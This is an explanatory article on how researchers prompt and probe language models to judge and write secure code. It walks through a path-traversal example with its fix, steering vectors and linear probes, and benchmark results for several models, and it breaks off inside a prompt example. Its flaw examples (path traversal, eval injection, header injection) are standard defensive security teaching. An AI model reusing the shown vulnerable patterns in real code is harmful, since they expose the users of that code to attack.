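# Prompting and Probing Language Models for Security and Safety Judgements

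## Why a model that knows about security may still get it wrong

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. Programmers use such models to write and review code, but the models often write programs with security flaws and often misjudge whether a given program has one. Researchers study these failures by prompting, which means giving the model a question or an instruction in words, and by probing, which means training a small classifier on the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. The classifier may detect a flaw that the model's answer misses, and it is then unclear what it means to say that the model knows about the flaw. The same difficulty arises outside code, for instance when a model judges whether a request is dangerous.

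### One function and its fix

A short Python function is enough to show the problem. It returns a document whose name comes from the user.

```python
import os

def read_document(name):
    path = os.path.join("/srv/docs", name)
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

A user who asks for `../../etc/passwd` instead of `report.txt` gets the system's list of accounts, because the operating system reads each `..` as "go up one directory". Plain `/etc/passwd` works too, since `os.path.join` discards the first part when the second begins with a slash. This type of flaw is called path traversal. It has its own entry, *CWE-22*, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of types of software flaw, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry includes a Python script with the same `os.path.join` mistake. Path traversal ranks sixth in MITRE's *2025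 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

The repaired function works out where the path really leads, and only then checks that it is still inside the document directory.

```python
def read_document(name):
    base = os.path.realpath("/srv/docs")
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(base, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([base, path]) != base:
        raise ValueError("outside the document directory")
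    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

The code must resolve a path before checking that it begins with `/srv/docs`, because `/srv/docs/../../etc/passwd` also begins that way but resolves to `/etc/passwd`. Deleting one `../` doesn't fix the flaw, because the attacker can write three. A flawed function and its repaired version form a vulnerable-fixed pair. These pairs are the basic test material in this field because the two versions differ in little except the flaw.

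A researcher can use a model on this example in three ways. She can give it the first line and a comment saying what the function should do, and let it write the body. She can give it a finished version and ask whether the code is safe; the yes or no is the written verdict. Or she can run the finished version through the model and examine its internal activations instead of its answer.

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. These vectors, called activations, pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones, so the vector at the last token of `read_document` can carry information about the whole function.

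After the last layer the model has to turn a vector into a word. It stores one output vector u for every token in its vocabulary and compares each of them with the final activation h:

p(token k) = exp(uₖ · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h)

If the text so far ends in a yes-or-no question, the odds of "yes" against "no" therefore depend only on (u_yes − u_no) · h. A logit readout takes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, without letting the model write anything.

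A linear probe computes a number of the same kind, w · h + b, from the activations at a chosen layer, but the researcher fits w and b to labelled examples, here functions already marked as vulnerable or fixed. The model's answer and the probe may therefore depend on different directions in the same vector, and the probe's direction can separate vulnerable from fixed code when the direction from "no" to "yes" does not. A probe only measures the activations, but a researcher can also change them by adding a steering vector v while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and then look at how the output changes. The simplest choice of v in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) is the average activation on secure code minus the average on vulnerable code.

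Prompt-based elicitation covers any method that works only through the text, such as instructions, descriptions of the flaw, worked examples, and requests to reason before answering. Yu and colleagues used a typical prompt for path traversal. It describes CWE-22, shows two vulnerable and two safe snippets, and asks for a simple yes or no on whether the next piece of code is susceptible.

### How often models write insecure code

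Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic count of vulnerabilities in model-written code in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They gave GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion assistant, 89 unfinished programs, each built so that a naive completion could contain a known weakness. Using manual inspection and CodeQL, a tool that scans source code for known bad patterns, they found about 40% of the 1,689 finished programs vulnerable. They did not check whether the programs worked.

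A security benchmark also needs to test whether programs work, since a program that does nothing is secure. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) runs every program against two sets of tests, one for function and one for security, and judges it by its behavior. In a C task, for example, the security test can check for reads outside the permitted memory. Every task has a reference solution that passes both sets, so they can all be solved securely. The task descriptions contain no security hints, not even a variable with "safe" in its name, because they are meant to resemble requests from a user who has not thought about attackers.

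In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran this benchmark on 32 models from seven families, one each from OpenAI, Google and five makers of models with downloadable weights. They followed each family over three successive releases. The 119 tasks span five programming languages and 31 CWEs, and 100 attempts per task gave 380,800 programs in total. The study's main measure is the functionality-security gap, the share of programs that work but are insecure. If pᵢ of the 100 programs for task i pass the functional tests and bᵢ pass both the functional and the security tests, the gap for a single attempt is the average of (pᵢ − bᵢ)/100 over all tasks.

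For the newest flagship in each family, the gap runs from 0.13 (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 0.28 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Gemini's code worked 94% of the time, so roughly three in ten of its working programs had a flaw that the tests could exploit. These figures are lower than Copilot's 40%, but the two studies used different tasks and judges, so comparing them doesn't show how fast models have improved. The trend within the newer study is more reliable. In every family, the newest release writes more code that is both working and secure than the first of the three did, but no family has closed the gap. OpenAI's gap fell from 0.30 to 0.13, and all of that drop had happened by GPT-5. Google's barely changed, because its models improved at writing working code about as fast as they improved at writing secure code.

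Path traversal (CWE-22) is still one of the flaws that models struggle to avoid. At least half of the working programs on these tasks were insecure for every one of the newest models except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some CWEs have only one or two tasks in the benchmark, so a figure for a single flaw is weak evidence about that flaw in general. The study leaves out Anthropic's Claude models because earlier work had already followed them on the same benchmark and found their gap narrowing.

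Santos de Moura and colleagues also computed the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which for task i is 1 − C(100 − pᵢ, k)/C(100, k), with bᵢ in place of pᵢ for code that is also secure. The gap between these two probabilities is smaller at fifty attempts than at one in every family. So on a fair number of tasks, the models can produce a secure version but often produce an insecure one on a single attempt.

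### Four explanations

In July 2025, Yu and colleagues asked whether the weakness comes from "insufficient learning about code vulnerabilities" or from "ineffective prompting". They leaned towards prompting, because linear probes told vulnerable code from secure code better than the models' written verdicts did. There are two other ways a model can fail, and `read_document` can illustrate all four.

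The model may never have learned the relevant fact. If its training never taught it that `os.path.join` drops the base directory when the name begins with a slash, no wording of the question will bring that out. Such a gap is unlikely in a current model for a flaw as famous as path traversal. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that current systems score far above chance on questions about standard secure-coding rules. They were weakest at causal reasoning about low-level rules for C and C++, so missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for mistakes there.

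The model may instead have learned the fact, but the question fails to bring it out. Yu and colleagues call this poor elicitation "ineffective prompting". A prompt that allows only a yes or no gives the model no room to trace `name` from the argument to the call to `open`. A model may also favour one answer regardless of the code, as several of the models they tested favoured "secure". In both cases, the activations could contain the information even though the verdict is no better than chance.

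A model may also fail to apply what it knows, writing a flaw that it recognises when someone asks about it. Pearce and colleagues pointed to a mechanism in 2021. A language model produces the most likely continuation of the text in front of it, which need not be the best code, and much of the code it learned from is insecure. Patir and colleagues separate several versions of this failure. A model may know a rule but not see that it applies, use a plausible but incomplete defence (for example, deleting `../` once), or put the right check in the wrong place.

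The best evidence that current models fail to apply security knowledge they have comes from Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They removed code at the site of known memory flaws in five real C and C++ projects and had coding agents, which are models that open files, edit them and run tools on their own, fill it in. Each task came in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions fell by 35.4 percentage points on average across five models; for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. When the agents that had written vulnerable solutions were asked to review their own code for bugs, they identified the flaw they had introduced in 69.9% of cases.

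That figure should be read with caution. The follow-up covered only solutions that really were vulnerable, so there is no false-alarm rate, and asking a model to look for bugs strongly hints that there are some. I would treat this result separately from poor elicitation, although it could be classed that way because a request for code is also a prompt. The remedies differ, since a better question about safety does not help a model that already answers the question correctly.

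The last possibility is that the model has not been shown enough code to decide. Whether `read_document` is dangerous depends on what its callers pass to it. If every caller passes one of three fixed file names, there is nothing to exploit. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives an example from PJSIP, a library for internet telephony, in which a function reads the next character of a buffer without checking that the buffer still has one. The function looks harmless on its own. The flaw is visible only with the calling code, which moves the reading position past the end of the buffer when the input is malformed.

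How common this is depends heavily on the definition. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 vulnerable functions from widely used datasets and concluded that every one needed context from outside the function. It used a demanding standard, counting a function as needing context if different surrounding code would stop it being vulnerable. By that standard `read_document` needs context too, because a caller could clean the name first. Yet most reviewers would flag it immediately, since they assume that arguments may be hostile. The result is therefore a serious warning about the labels in these datasets, but weaker evidence that the functions cannot be judged sensibly on their own.

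### Telling them apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern when a researcher runs the same few tests on the same flaw.

| Explanation | Question about the rule, no code | Verdict on a vulnerable-fixed pair | Linear probe on the pair | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Wrong | Chance under every wording | Near chance | Training, or stating the rule in the prompt |
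| Poor elicitation | Right | Chance under some wordings, better under others | Above chance | Another wording, examples, room to reason |
| Unapplied knowledge | Right | Right | Above chance | A reminder while writing, or a separate review |
| Missing context | Right | Chance under every wording | Near chance | The calling code and type definitions |

Missing knowledge and missing context look the same in the two middle columns. A researcher who only collects verdicts on isolated functions, as much of the work on vulnerability detection does, cannot tell which one the model lacks. Asking the model about the rule helps, and so does adding the missing code, though *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) found that simply putting more surrounding code into the input does not solve the problem. If accuracy rises with the extra code, context was missing. If it stays flat, context may still be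 the problem, because the researcher may have added the wrong code, or so much of it that the relevant line got lost.

Evidence from prompts is lopsided in the same way. One successful wording shows that the model had the knowledge, but it may still have that knowledge even if twenty other wordings fail. A probe seems to avoid this problem because it does not depend on the model's answer. However, a patched function is usually longer because it has an extra check, so a probe might learn to detect longer functions and nothing about security.

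More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model might know the rule about `..`, not know what `os.path.join` does with a leading slash, and skip the check when writing code even for the case it knows. It would then answer a general question about path traversal correctly and still fail on half of the attacks, so the question about the rule has to be as specific as the flaw. Asking that question is also the easiest of these tests to run, since it needs neither the model's weights nor any code.

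## Measure what the model knows separately from the code it writes

A researcher learns little from a model's score on a security quiz without also testing code that the model wrote. A model that does badly on both probably lacks the knowledge, but one that passes the quiz and still writes exploitable code has some other problem. In June 2026, Patir and colleagues ran both tests together in a framework they named KAUGE (Knowledge-Actuation Unified Gap Evaluation), where "actuation" means applying a known rule when writing code.

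The quiz questions come from secure coding principles, which are short instructions such as "use parameterized queries". Principles are easier to turn into questions than CWE numbers, because a CWE number identifies what went wrong in a program, not what the programmer should do. Validating input protects against many CWEs, and preventing a single CWE can take several principles.

### A quiz on 456 rules

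Patir and colleagues took 218 rules from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance, and 238 from the CERT coding standards for C and C++. A language model turned each rule into questions with fixed answers, and a second model removed questions that were unclear or unanswerable, leaving 6,382 questions of four kinds.

| Kind | What it tests | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | What a rule says | Do two differently worded rules about central access checks mean the same thing? |
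| Causal | Why breaking it is dangerous | One user can fetch another's profile. Is the cause unsanitised input or a missing permission check? |
| Procedural | How to apply it | Several services check permissions in their own way and some skip the check. Which fix is best? |
| Contextual | When it applies | Only auditors may run a function, and the system checks the user's role first. Is access control in place? |

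The quiz tested four models. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is an open-weight model from Alibaba. SafeCoder and PurpCodeRL are versions of it with extra security training, which used labelled examples for SafeCoder and reinforcement learning for PurpCodeRL. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini is a compact OpenAI model for writing code.

All four models did well, averaging 94% to 97% on the OWASP rules, 87% to 91% on CERT C and 86% to 89% on CERT C++. For both CERT standards, every model did worst on causal questions, though these eight results are not independent because three of the four models started from the same weights. This weakness could matter in practice, because a programmer who knows that input needs validating but not what makes it dangerous may check the wrong property. Security training did not raise the scores. SafeCoder stayed within a point of the original Qwen model, and PurpCodeRL did slightly worse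 on OWASP.

### Tests that run the code

To test the code, Patir and colleagues used two benchmarks that run each program instead of scanning its text. Scanners can miss insecure code and flag secure code. Peng and colleagues showed that CodeQL caught two insecure ways of checking a web address, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. Code can also pass a scan without doing its task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that techniques for making model-written code safer often delete the vulnerable lines or produce code unrelated to the task.

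CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has 119 tasks that each require a single function. Every task has a secure reference solution and at least one insecure solution that passes the functional tests but fails a security test, which proves that working code for the task can be insecure. Some security tests impose a time limit because a malicious input could make the program hang. Peng and colleagues deliberately kept the functional requirements easy so that a model would seldom fail for reasons unrelated to security.

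*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a much larger task, writing the whole server side of a web application. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. One scenario is a calculator that receives an arithmetic expression as text. The shortest solution passes the text to the language's `eval` function, which lets a user run any code on the server. Security experts wrote the attacks for each scenario. Some use the application's public interface, and others inspect its files and database afterwards, for instance for badly stored passwords. A successful attack proves that the application is insecure, but an application that survives them all may still have other flaws, so the security scores are upper bounds.

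Suppose a model writes one program for each of N tasks. W of them pass the functional tests, and S of those W also pass the security tests. Two rates follow:

functional-and-secure rate = S / N

security among working programs = S / W

The second rate can rise while the model gets less useful, because breaking an insecure program removes it from W. The results below are in percent. "Self-critique" means the model reviews its own answer for problems and rewrites it. The agent scaffold is OpenAI's Codex, which gives the model a file system, a shell and a development environment.

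| Model and method | Works: CWEval | Works: BaxBench | Works and secure: CWEval | Works and secure: BaxBench | Secure among working: CWEval | Secure among working: BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, plain prompt | 68.9 | 12.8 | 41.2 | 3.8 | 59.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, security-aware prompt | 68.1 | 12.2 | 42.9 | 5.1 | 63.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, self-critique | 48.7 | 13.5 | 37.0 | 7.4 | 75.9 | 54.7 |
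| SafeCoder (security fine-tuning) | 65.5 | 17.1 | 40.3 | 8.4 | 61.5 | 49.3 |
| PurpCodeRL (security reinforcement learning) | 51.3 | 9.9 | 30.3 | 4.6 | 59.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, plain prompt | 84.9 | 52.6 | 60.5 | 34.2 | 71.3 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, security-aware prompt | 82.4 | 53.8 | 72.3 | 38.3 | 87.8 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, self-critique | 59.7 | 38.5 | 57.1 | 30.6 | 95.8 | 79.5 |
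| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, agent scaffold | 96.6 | 58.2 | 91.6 | 41.8 | 94.8 | 71.9 |

An appendix to the same paper gives SafeCoder 4.8% instead of 8.4% on BaxBench, but the paper's breakdown by programming language agrees with 8.4%.

### When a fix breaks the program

With self-critique, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had its highest share of secure programs among those that worked, on both benchmarks. But on CWEval it solved fewer tasks securely (68, down from 72) because it wrote fewer working programs (71, down from 101).

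Patir and colleagues looked at individual programs to see why. One CWEval task lists files with the shell command `ls -1`, and a user's input could inject a second command. After criticising its own code, Qwen2.5 replaced the shell command with a filesystem library. This blocked the attack, but the program failed the functional test. Another task uses AES encryption in CBC mode, which needs a starting value that an attacker cannot predict. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to GCM, a mode that also detects tampering, and failed the test because the benchmark decrypts the result as CBC. Keeping CBC and using an unpredictable starting value would have been enough.

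Supplying outside knowledge can have the same effect. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) gave Qwen3-Coder-30B relevant CWE descriptions before it wrote a function that stores HTTP header values. In four of five attempts, the model wrote a check so strict that it rejected an ordinary list of languages such as `en-US, en; q=0.9`. When Patir and colleagues named the relevant principle in the prompt, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 12.4 points, but the share of programs that were both working and secure fell by 1.1 points.

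The milder security-aware prompt worked better for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. On CWEval, 20 tasks went from failing the security test to passing it and 6 went from passing to failing, with no significant loss of working programs. Security training helped SafeCoder on BaxBench but made little difference on CWEval. PurpCodeRL produced so many fewer working programs on CWEval that its functional-and-secure rate fell by 11 points.

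The agent scaffold did best on both benchmarks. It left the model's weights unchanged, and the agent never saw the results of the attacks, so the scaffold's gains came from better conditions for building software. The gains were uneven, and the share of the model's Ruby applications on BaxBench that worked fell from 32% with a plain prompt to zero with the scaffold.

### Four outcomes for working code

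A program can be secure without following the rule a researcher had in mind, or follow it and still be open to attack. To separate these cases, Patir and colleagues had two language models list, for each of 176 attacks, the sets of principles that would each be enough to stop it. A program counts as compliant if it follows every principle in at least one of those sets. The same two models judged compliance, and a further model call settled disagreements.

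In most cases the program followed the principles and the attack failed, which Patir and colleagues call principled success. SafeCoder, for example, passed a username and password to a database query as separate parameters, so an attacker could not rewrite the query. In 1,100 cases the program stopped the attack with a defence outside the listed sets. In one of these, a path traversal task, the Codex agent checked that the resolved path stayed inside the target directory, much like the repaired `read_document`. The judges marked the code non-compliant because they expected an allow-list or a particular way of normalising the path, so some of these cases reflect an incomplete list of defences.

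Of the programs that complied, 287 were still vulnerable. In one of them, SafeCoder validated a header value by checking that it was valid UTF-8 text. Line breaks are valid UTF-8, so an attacker could still add headers. The model had applied "validate input" to the wrong property. The remaining programs were exploitable and showed no sign of the relevant defence, which the paper calls actuation failure. In one of these, SafeCoder inserted a user's text into a web page without escaping it.

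The exact shares are uncertain. A human annotator's check of 100 compliance verdicts implies that the automated judges were right about 82% of the time, and the two judging models disagreed on a fifth of their individual labels. Some of the 287 may therefore be programs that never followed the principle.

### How much of the gap is about security

Patir and colleagues define the knowledge-actuation gap as the quiz score minus the functional-and-secure rate. They report a gap of 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench, but a simple average of the table's nine rows, using the quiz scores from their appendix, gives about 39 and 72. The gap also varies greatly within a benchmark. On CWEval, it is 49 points for Qwen2.5 with a plain prompt and less than one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in the agent scaffold.

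Subtracting these two numbers mixes different failures. Every program either doesn't work, works but is insecure, or works and is secure, so the gap breaks down as follows:

gap = share not working + share working but insecure − share of quiz questions wrong

For Qwen2.5 on BaxBench, 87.2% of the applications did not work and 9.0% worked but were insecure, while the model got 9.4% of the quiz wrong. Adding the first two figures and subtracting the third gives a gap of 86.8 points, almost all of it from applications that did not work. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini produced no working Rust applications under any method, and each of those failures widens the gap regardless of how well the model does on the quiz. Averaged over the nine rows, the share of applications that worked but were insecure is 17 points on CWEval and about 10 on BaxBench. By this measure, BaxBench has the smaller security problem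 despite its larger reported gap, but only because so few of its applications worked well enough for the attacks to be a meaningful test.

The share of code that works but is insecure, which Santos de Moura and colleagues used as the functionality-security gap, is a better guide to knowledge that a model has but doesn't apply. Among the newest flagship models they compared, even the lowest share was 13%.

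The size of the gap also depends on the tasks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov, funded by the security company Checkmarx. Four models released in 2026 solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, but only 24% to 36% of the answers were also free of the intended flaw. One of the two benchmarks, CyberSecEval, uses a pattern detector instead of attacks, so these figures are not comparable with those from CWEval.

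### Does a high quiz score show that the model knew?

Picking the right answer is easier than producing it. Five of the nine question formats have only two possible answers, so a model that knows a share q of the answers and guesses the rest would score q + (1 − q)/2 on them. A score of 87% would then mean that it knew 74%. The wording of the questions also gives hints. Asking whether access control is in place prompts the model to consider access control, whereas the CWEval tasks deliberately leave out such hints.

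The quiz may also test knowledge at the wrong level of detail. SafeCoder's UTF-8 check could come from a model that knows the general rule but has never learned that line breaks split a header. Patir and colleagues treat such cases as a failure to turn an abstract principle into a specific defence, but without a quiz question about line breaks, missing knowledge explains them equally well.

A language model wrote the questions and the answer key, and some of its answers are wrong. A human annotator checked 100 questions and found that 93% of the reference answers were correct, with a margin of error from 86% to 97%. A model that always answered correctly would lose marks wherever the key was wrong, yet scores on the OWASP questions reached 96.5%. The OWASP reference answers may be more accurate than the rest, or the tested models may share some mistakes with the model that wrote the key.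 The annotator also found that only 84% of the questions clearly tested the intended rule.

Across ten models, the rank correlation between the quiz score and the functional-and-secure rate was 0.71 on CWEval and 0.63 on BaxBench, the latter just short of the usual threshold for significance. Nine of the ten models scored between 88% and 92% on the quiz, but their CWEval rates ranged from 29% to 61%. The tenth, CodeLlama-13B, came last on both the quiz and CWEval, and without it the CWEval correlation drops to about 0.60. More capable models would probably do better on both tests anyway, so the correlation is weak evidence that teaching a model more rules would improve its code.

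Secure code is also weak evidence of knowledge. Santos de Moura and colleagues pooled results from 32 models on tasks that involve checking a digital signature. Of the working programs, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python. The insecure Go programs accepted any algorithm of the right family, while the Python library won't run unless the programmer names one. The lower rate in Python is probably due to this requirement rather than a better understanding of signatures.

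### What is left after the objections

The most convincing evidence for unapplied knowledge in KAUGE comes from comparing one model with itself. With a generic security-aware prompt that did not explain the defence each task needed, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini gained 20 tasks on the CWEval security test and lost 6. With only one attempt per task, some of those changes are luck, but a split that uneven would be rare if the prompt did nothing (p = 0.009). The model therefore already had what it needed to write the secure version for most of the 20 tasks. Comparing scaffolds supports the same conclusion, since the same weights solved 109 of the 119 tasks securely with a shell and 72 without one. Neither comparison depends on the quiz.

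Vero and colleagues saw a similar effect on BaxBench. In some scenarios, such as a logging service and a message board, models that mostly wrote insecure applications wrote almost only secure ones after a security reminder. In several cases that Kabanov audited, the models wrote the exact defence in their planning notes and then produced the vulnerable version anyway. This is more direct evidence than a quiz because the knowledge and the mistake appear in the same piece of work, but Lagonsin's report does not give a rate.

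Missing knowledge still accounts for some failures. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 publicly deployed applications that AI agents had built almost entirely from plain-language requests, and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. They traced the flaws to defects of memory, objective and knowledge. A general quiz cannot show which kind of defect caused a given flaw.

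A researcher could learn more by pairing the tests task by task. For every program that works but fails its security test, she would ask the model an open question about that flaw, such as what happens when a header value contains a line break. If the answer is correct, the model had the fact but did not use it when writing the code, and a change to the prompt may help.

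## Change the prompt and see whether the code becomes safer

Changing the prompt can make code safer and can also reveal knowledge the model already had. Suppose a model writes the insecure `read_document`, then writes the repaired version once a researcher adds "CWE-22, path traversal" to the request. That phrase doesn't mention resolving the path or comparing it with the base directory. The model must already have had the knowledge to write that defence, but the first prompt didn't elicit it.

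A failed prompt proves much less than a successful one, because a better prompt may exist. In *SecureForge* (2026), a prompt produced by an optimisation procedure reduced weaknesses more than either a security-aware request or a request that also described the relevant CWE. A researcher who had tried only those two requests would have underestimated the models. In *PRECEPT* (2026), coding agents repaired a flaw and then wrote the same type of flaw in later sessions, even when given published secure-coding principles. Principles refined on the agents' own work cut the recurrence rate from 26.7% to 11.5%.

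When a prompt leads a model to write secure code, that is evidence only that the model can supply what the prompt left out. If the prompt tells the model to resolve the path and reject anything outside `/srv/docs`, a secure function shows that the model can follow instructions and little else. The success may also be luck. A model that writes secure code one time in five will probably do so under at least one of ten useless prompts. Changes as small as one character can also alter how secure the code is. The best safeguard is a control prompt of the same form with irrelevant content.

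### Asking for secure code

The least specific prompt just asks the model for secure code. Results vary widely, and two 2026 studies found very small effects.

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 150 cryptographic programming tasks in Python, each in three versions. The insecure version suggests a bad shortcut, such as switching off certificate checks "for compatibility". The neutral version calls for production-ready code, and the secure version requires good practice and forbids known mistakes. Seven models answered every prompt five times, and GPT-4o checked the code for 58 types of flaw. It found at least one flaw in 76.9% of programs written with insecure wording, 74.2% with neutral wording and 71.7% with secure wording. But GPT-5.1 Codex produced flawed programs less often with the insecure wording (65.3%) than with the secure wording (73.7%).

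The secure prompts in CIPHER are more specific than a general request, so their small effect is surprising. The effect is small partly because a single flaw of any kind makes a program count as insecure. Manolov and colleagues found that the secure wording often prevented the flaw a task targeted, but the code still contained others that the prompt had not mentioned. If a program can go wrong in five independent ways, each with probability 0.23, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.77⁵, or 73%. A prompt that completely removes one of the five lowers this only to 1 − 0.77⁴, or 65%.

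Some of the 58 types are also hard to avoid. One covers keeping a password in an immutable buffer. Python strings are immutable, so a strict judge could flag almost any function that takes a password as a string. Humans audited 210 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with about 86%.

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports the other weak result. Across 50 tasks and five models, an explicit security instruction lowered the share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of 10 programs out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 points, while Llama 3.3 70B got 2 points worse. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, whose analysis engine scored the code. The engine looks for suspicious patterns, then uses Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to find an input that triggers the flaw.

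Instructing the models to guard against integer overflow hardly changed the results for memory allocation. Blain and Noiseux conclude that training has fixed the insecure pattern too firmly for a prompt to override. Another possible explanation is that some of the flagged programs may not have needed an overflow check. The typical flagged line is `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, and the scoring uses Z3 to search for an `n` that makes the multiplication wrap around in 32-bit arithmetic. On a 64-bit machine, no positive `int` is large enough to make it wrap around. However, Blain and Noiseux did trigger six of seven selected findings in running code.

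In other work, the effect depends on the flaw and the model. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) compared four prompts that put increasing emphasis on security. With GPT-4o, flaws from running text as program code (CWE-95) fell from 3.1% to 0.6%, but command injection (CWE-78) and unsafe loading of stored objects (CWE-502) remained common. The prompts had little effect on the smaller Llama 3.1-8B for the flaw types where GPT-4o improved.

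Sun and colleagues had agents fill in missing code in existing projects. They found that a generic security reminder increased the share of secure solutions, but insecure code nearby still influenced the results. Telling agents to be careful about existing code reduced the harm from insecure code nearby, but also the benefit from secure code.

Prompts that don't mention security can also affect how safe the code is. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models wrote more vulnerabilities as requests became less clear, complete and consistent. A security reminder could therefore make code safer just by clarifying the task.

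### Review and repair

A researcher can also ask a model to review its code for security after writing it. Blain and Noiseux asked models to review 89 programs they had written, for each of which Z3 had found an input that triggered a vulnerability. The models identified 70 of the programs as vulnerable (78.7%), ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to all 17 for Mistral Large. As in the self-review test by Sun and colleagues, every program was vulnerable, so the result doesn't measure how often the models would flag sound code.

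Repair is a stricter test because the model has to write the defence. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) ran CodeQL on code from eight models and sent each model the findings on its own programs. The basic message gave the type of flaw and its location in the code. A longer message added an explanation and a suggested fix, both written by GPT-4o.

On SecCodePLT, a benchmark of short Python tasks, 15.0% of GPT-4o's programs initially contained the flaw that the task targeted. The basic message reduced this to 9.7% and the longer one to 7.7%. About half of the targeted flaws therefore remained after the model was told what was wrong, where it was and how to fix it. Some of these remaining flaws may be false alarms, since CodeQL sometimes flags secure code.

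A more detailed message did not always help. On CyberSecEval, whose tasks come from real code, the basic message cut StarCoder2-15B's rate from 22.7% to 11.8%, but the longer one cut it only to 18.7%. If Yan and colleagues had tried only the longer message, they would have underestimated what StarCoder2 could fix. They also cite earlier work on repair in which at least one combination of prompt templates worked for every test case.

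Repair prompts are weak evidence about whether the model could identify which risk applied, because CodeQL had already identified it for the model. Self-critique in KAUGE was a harder test because the model had to find and fix its own flaws without outside help, and it often broke working programs.

### Hints that the model writes for itself

Yan and colleagues also tested a method that uses no outside information about the task. They first gave the model the task and asked it to list five vulnerabilities that its code might contain, each as a CWE number with a short description and no fixes. They then added the list to the coding prompt and asked the model to avoid those vulnerabilities.

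One of their tasks is a web function that deletes an image whose name comes from the user. The first hint in their example is CWE-22, with a note that an attacker could manipulate the file path to delete arbitrary files. `read_document` has the same flaw, but the outcome here is worse. The hint describes the danger, but the model still has to work out the check.

The table shows the percentage of SecCodePLT programs that contained the targeted flaw. For the last two columns, the researchers supplied the correct CWE, first as only a name and number, then with GPT-4o's explanation of how the flaw could arise in the task.

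| Model | Plain prompt | Own five hints | Correct CWE, name only | Correct CWE, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 11.2 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo got most of the benefit from their own hints. They could usually predict the risk and avoid it, so poor elicitation or unapplied knowledge explains their earlier failures better than missing knowledge does. CodeLlama-7B did not improve even when given the correct name of the risk. It may lack the defences or be bad at following instructions, and a failed prompt doesn't show which.

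The hints worked better when they included the targeted flaw. GPT-4o's list included it in 765 of 1,071 tasks, and in those tasks the rate fell from 14.0% to 0.4%. In the other 306, the rate fell from 17.6% to 8.2%. Even a list that missed the flaw helped GPT-4o, perhaps because the list prompted it to consider security in general. CodeLlama-7B's list included the targeted flaw in only 270 tasks, and the rate rose slightly when the list missed it.

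These numbers somewhat overstate the method's benefit. SecCodePLT builds its tasks by varying a few seed problems for each CWE, so its 1,071 tasks amount to far fewer independent tests. On SecurityEval, a more varied set of 121 tasks, GPT-4o still improved, from 25.6% to 13.2%, but GPT-3.5-turbo got worse, from 12.4% to 22.3%. CodeQL scored all of this code but doesn't check whether a program works.

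### Naming the likely weakness: BRACE

Prompts that name a weakness usually produce safer code than general requests. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes this as a consensus across studies and cites a method that cut vulnerabilities by 94.5% on one benchmark. That method gave the model the relevant defences and rules for the programming language, so its success reveals little about what the model already knew.

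Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two in *SPARK*. They argue that models' training data already contains plenty of security material, but that common, insecure coding patterns outweigh it. Their method adds a short cue to each request. They later revised the method and renamed it BRACE.

BRACE prepares the cue in three steps. First, a selector model reads the task and picks the weaknesses most likely to matter. BRACE then checks these picks against the CWE catalogue to catch made-up numbers and mismatched names. Finally, it writes a short block of text and places it after the task, so the model reads it just before writing code.

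In the first version, the block lists three weaknesses, each with its name, a description of at most 180 characters and up to two defences. It ends with an instruction to apply them. For `read_document`, a prompt in this format could look like this:

```text
Write a Python function read_document(name) that returns the
contents of a file stored in /srv/docs.

Write secure code.

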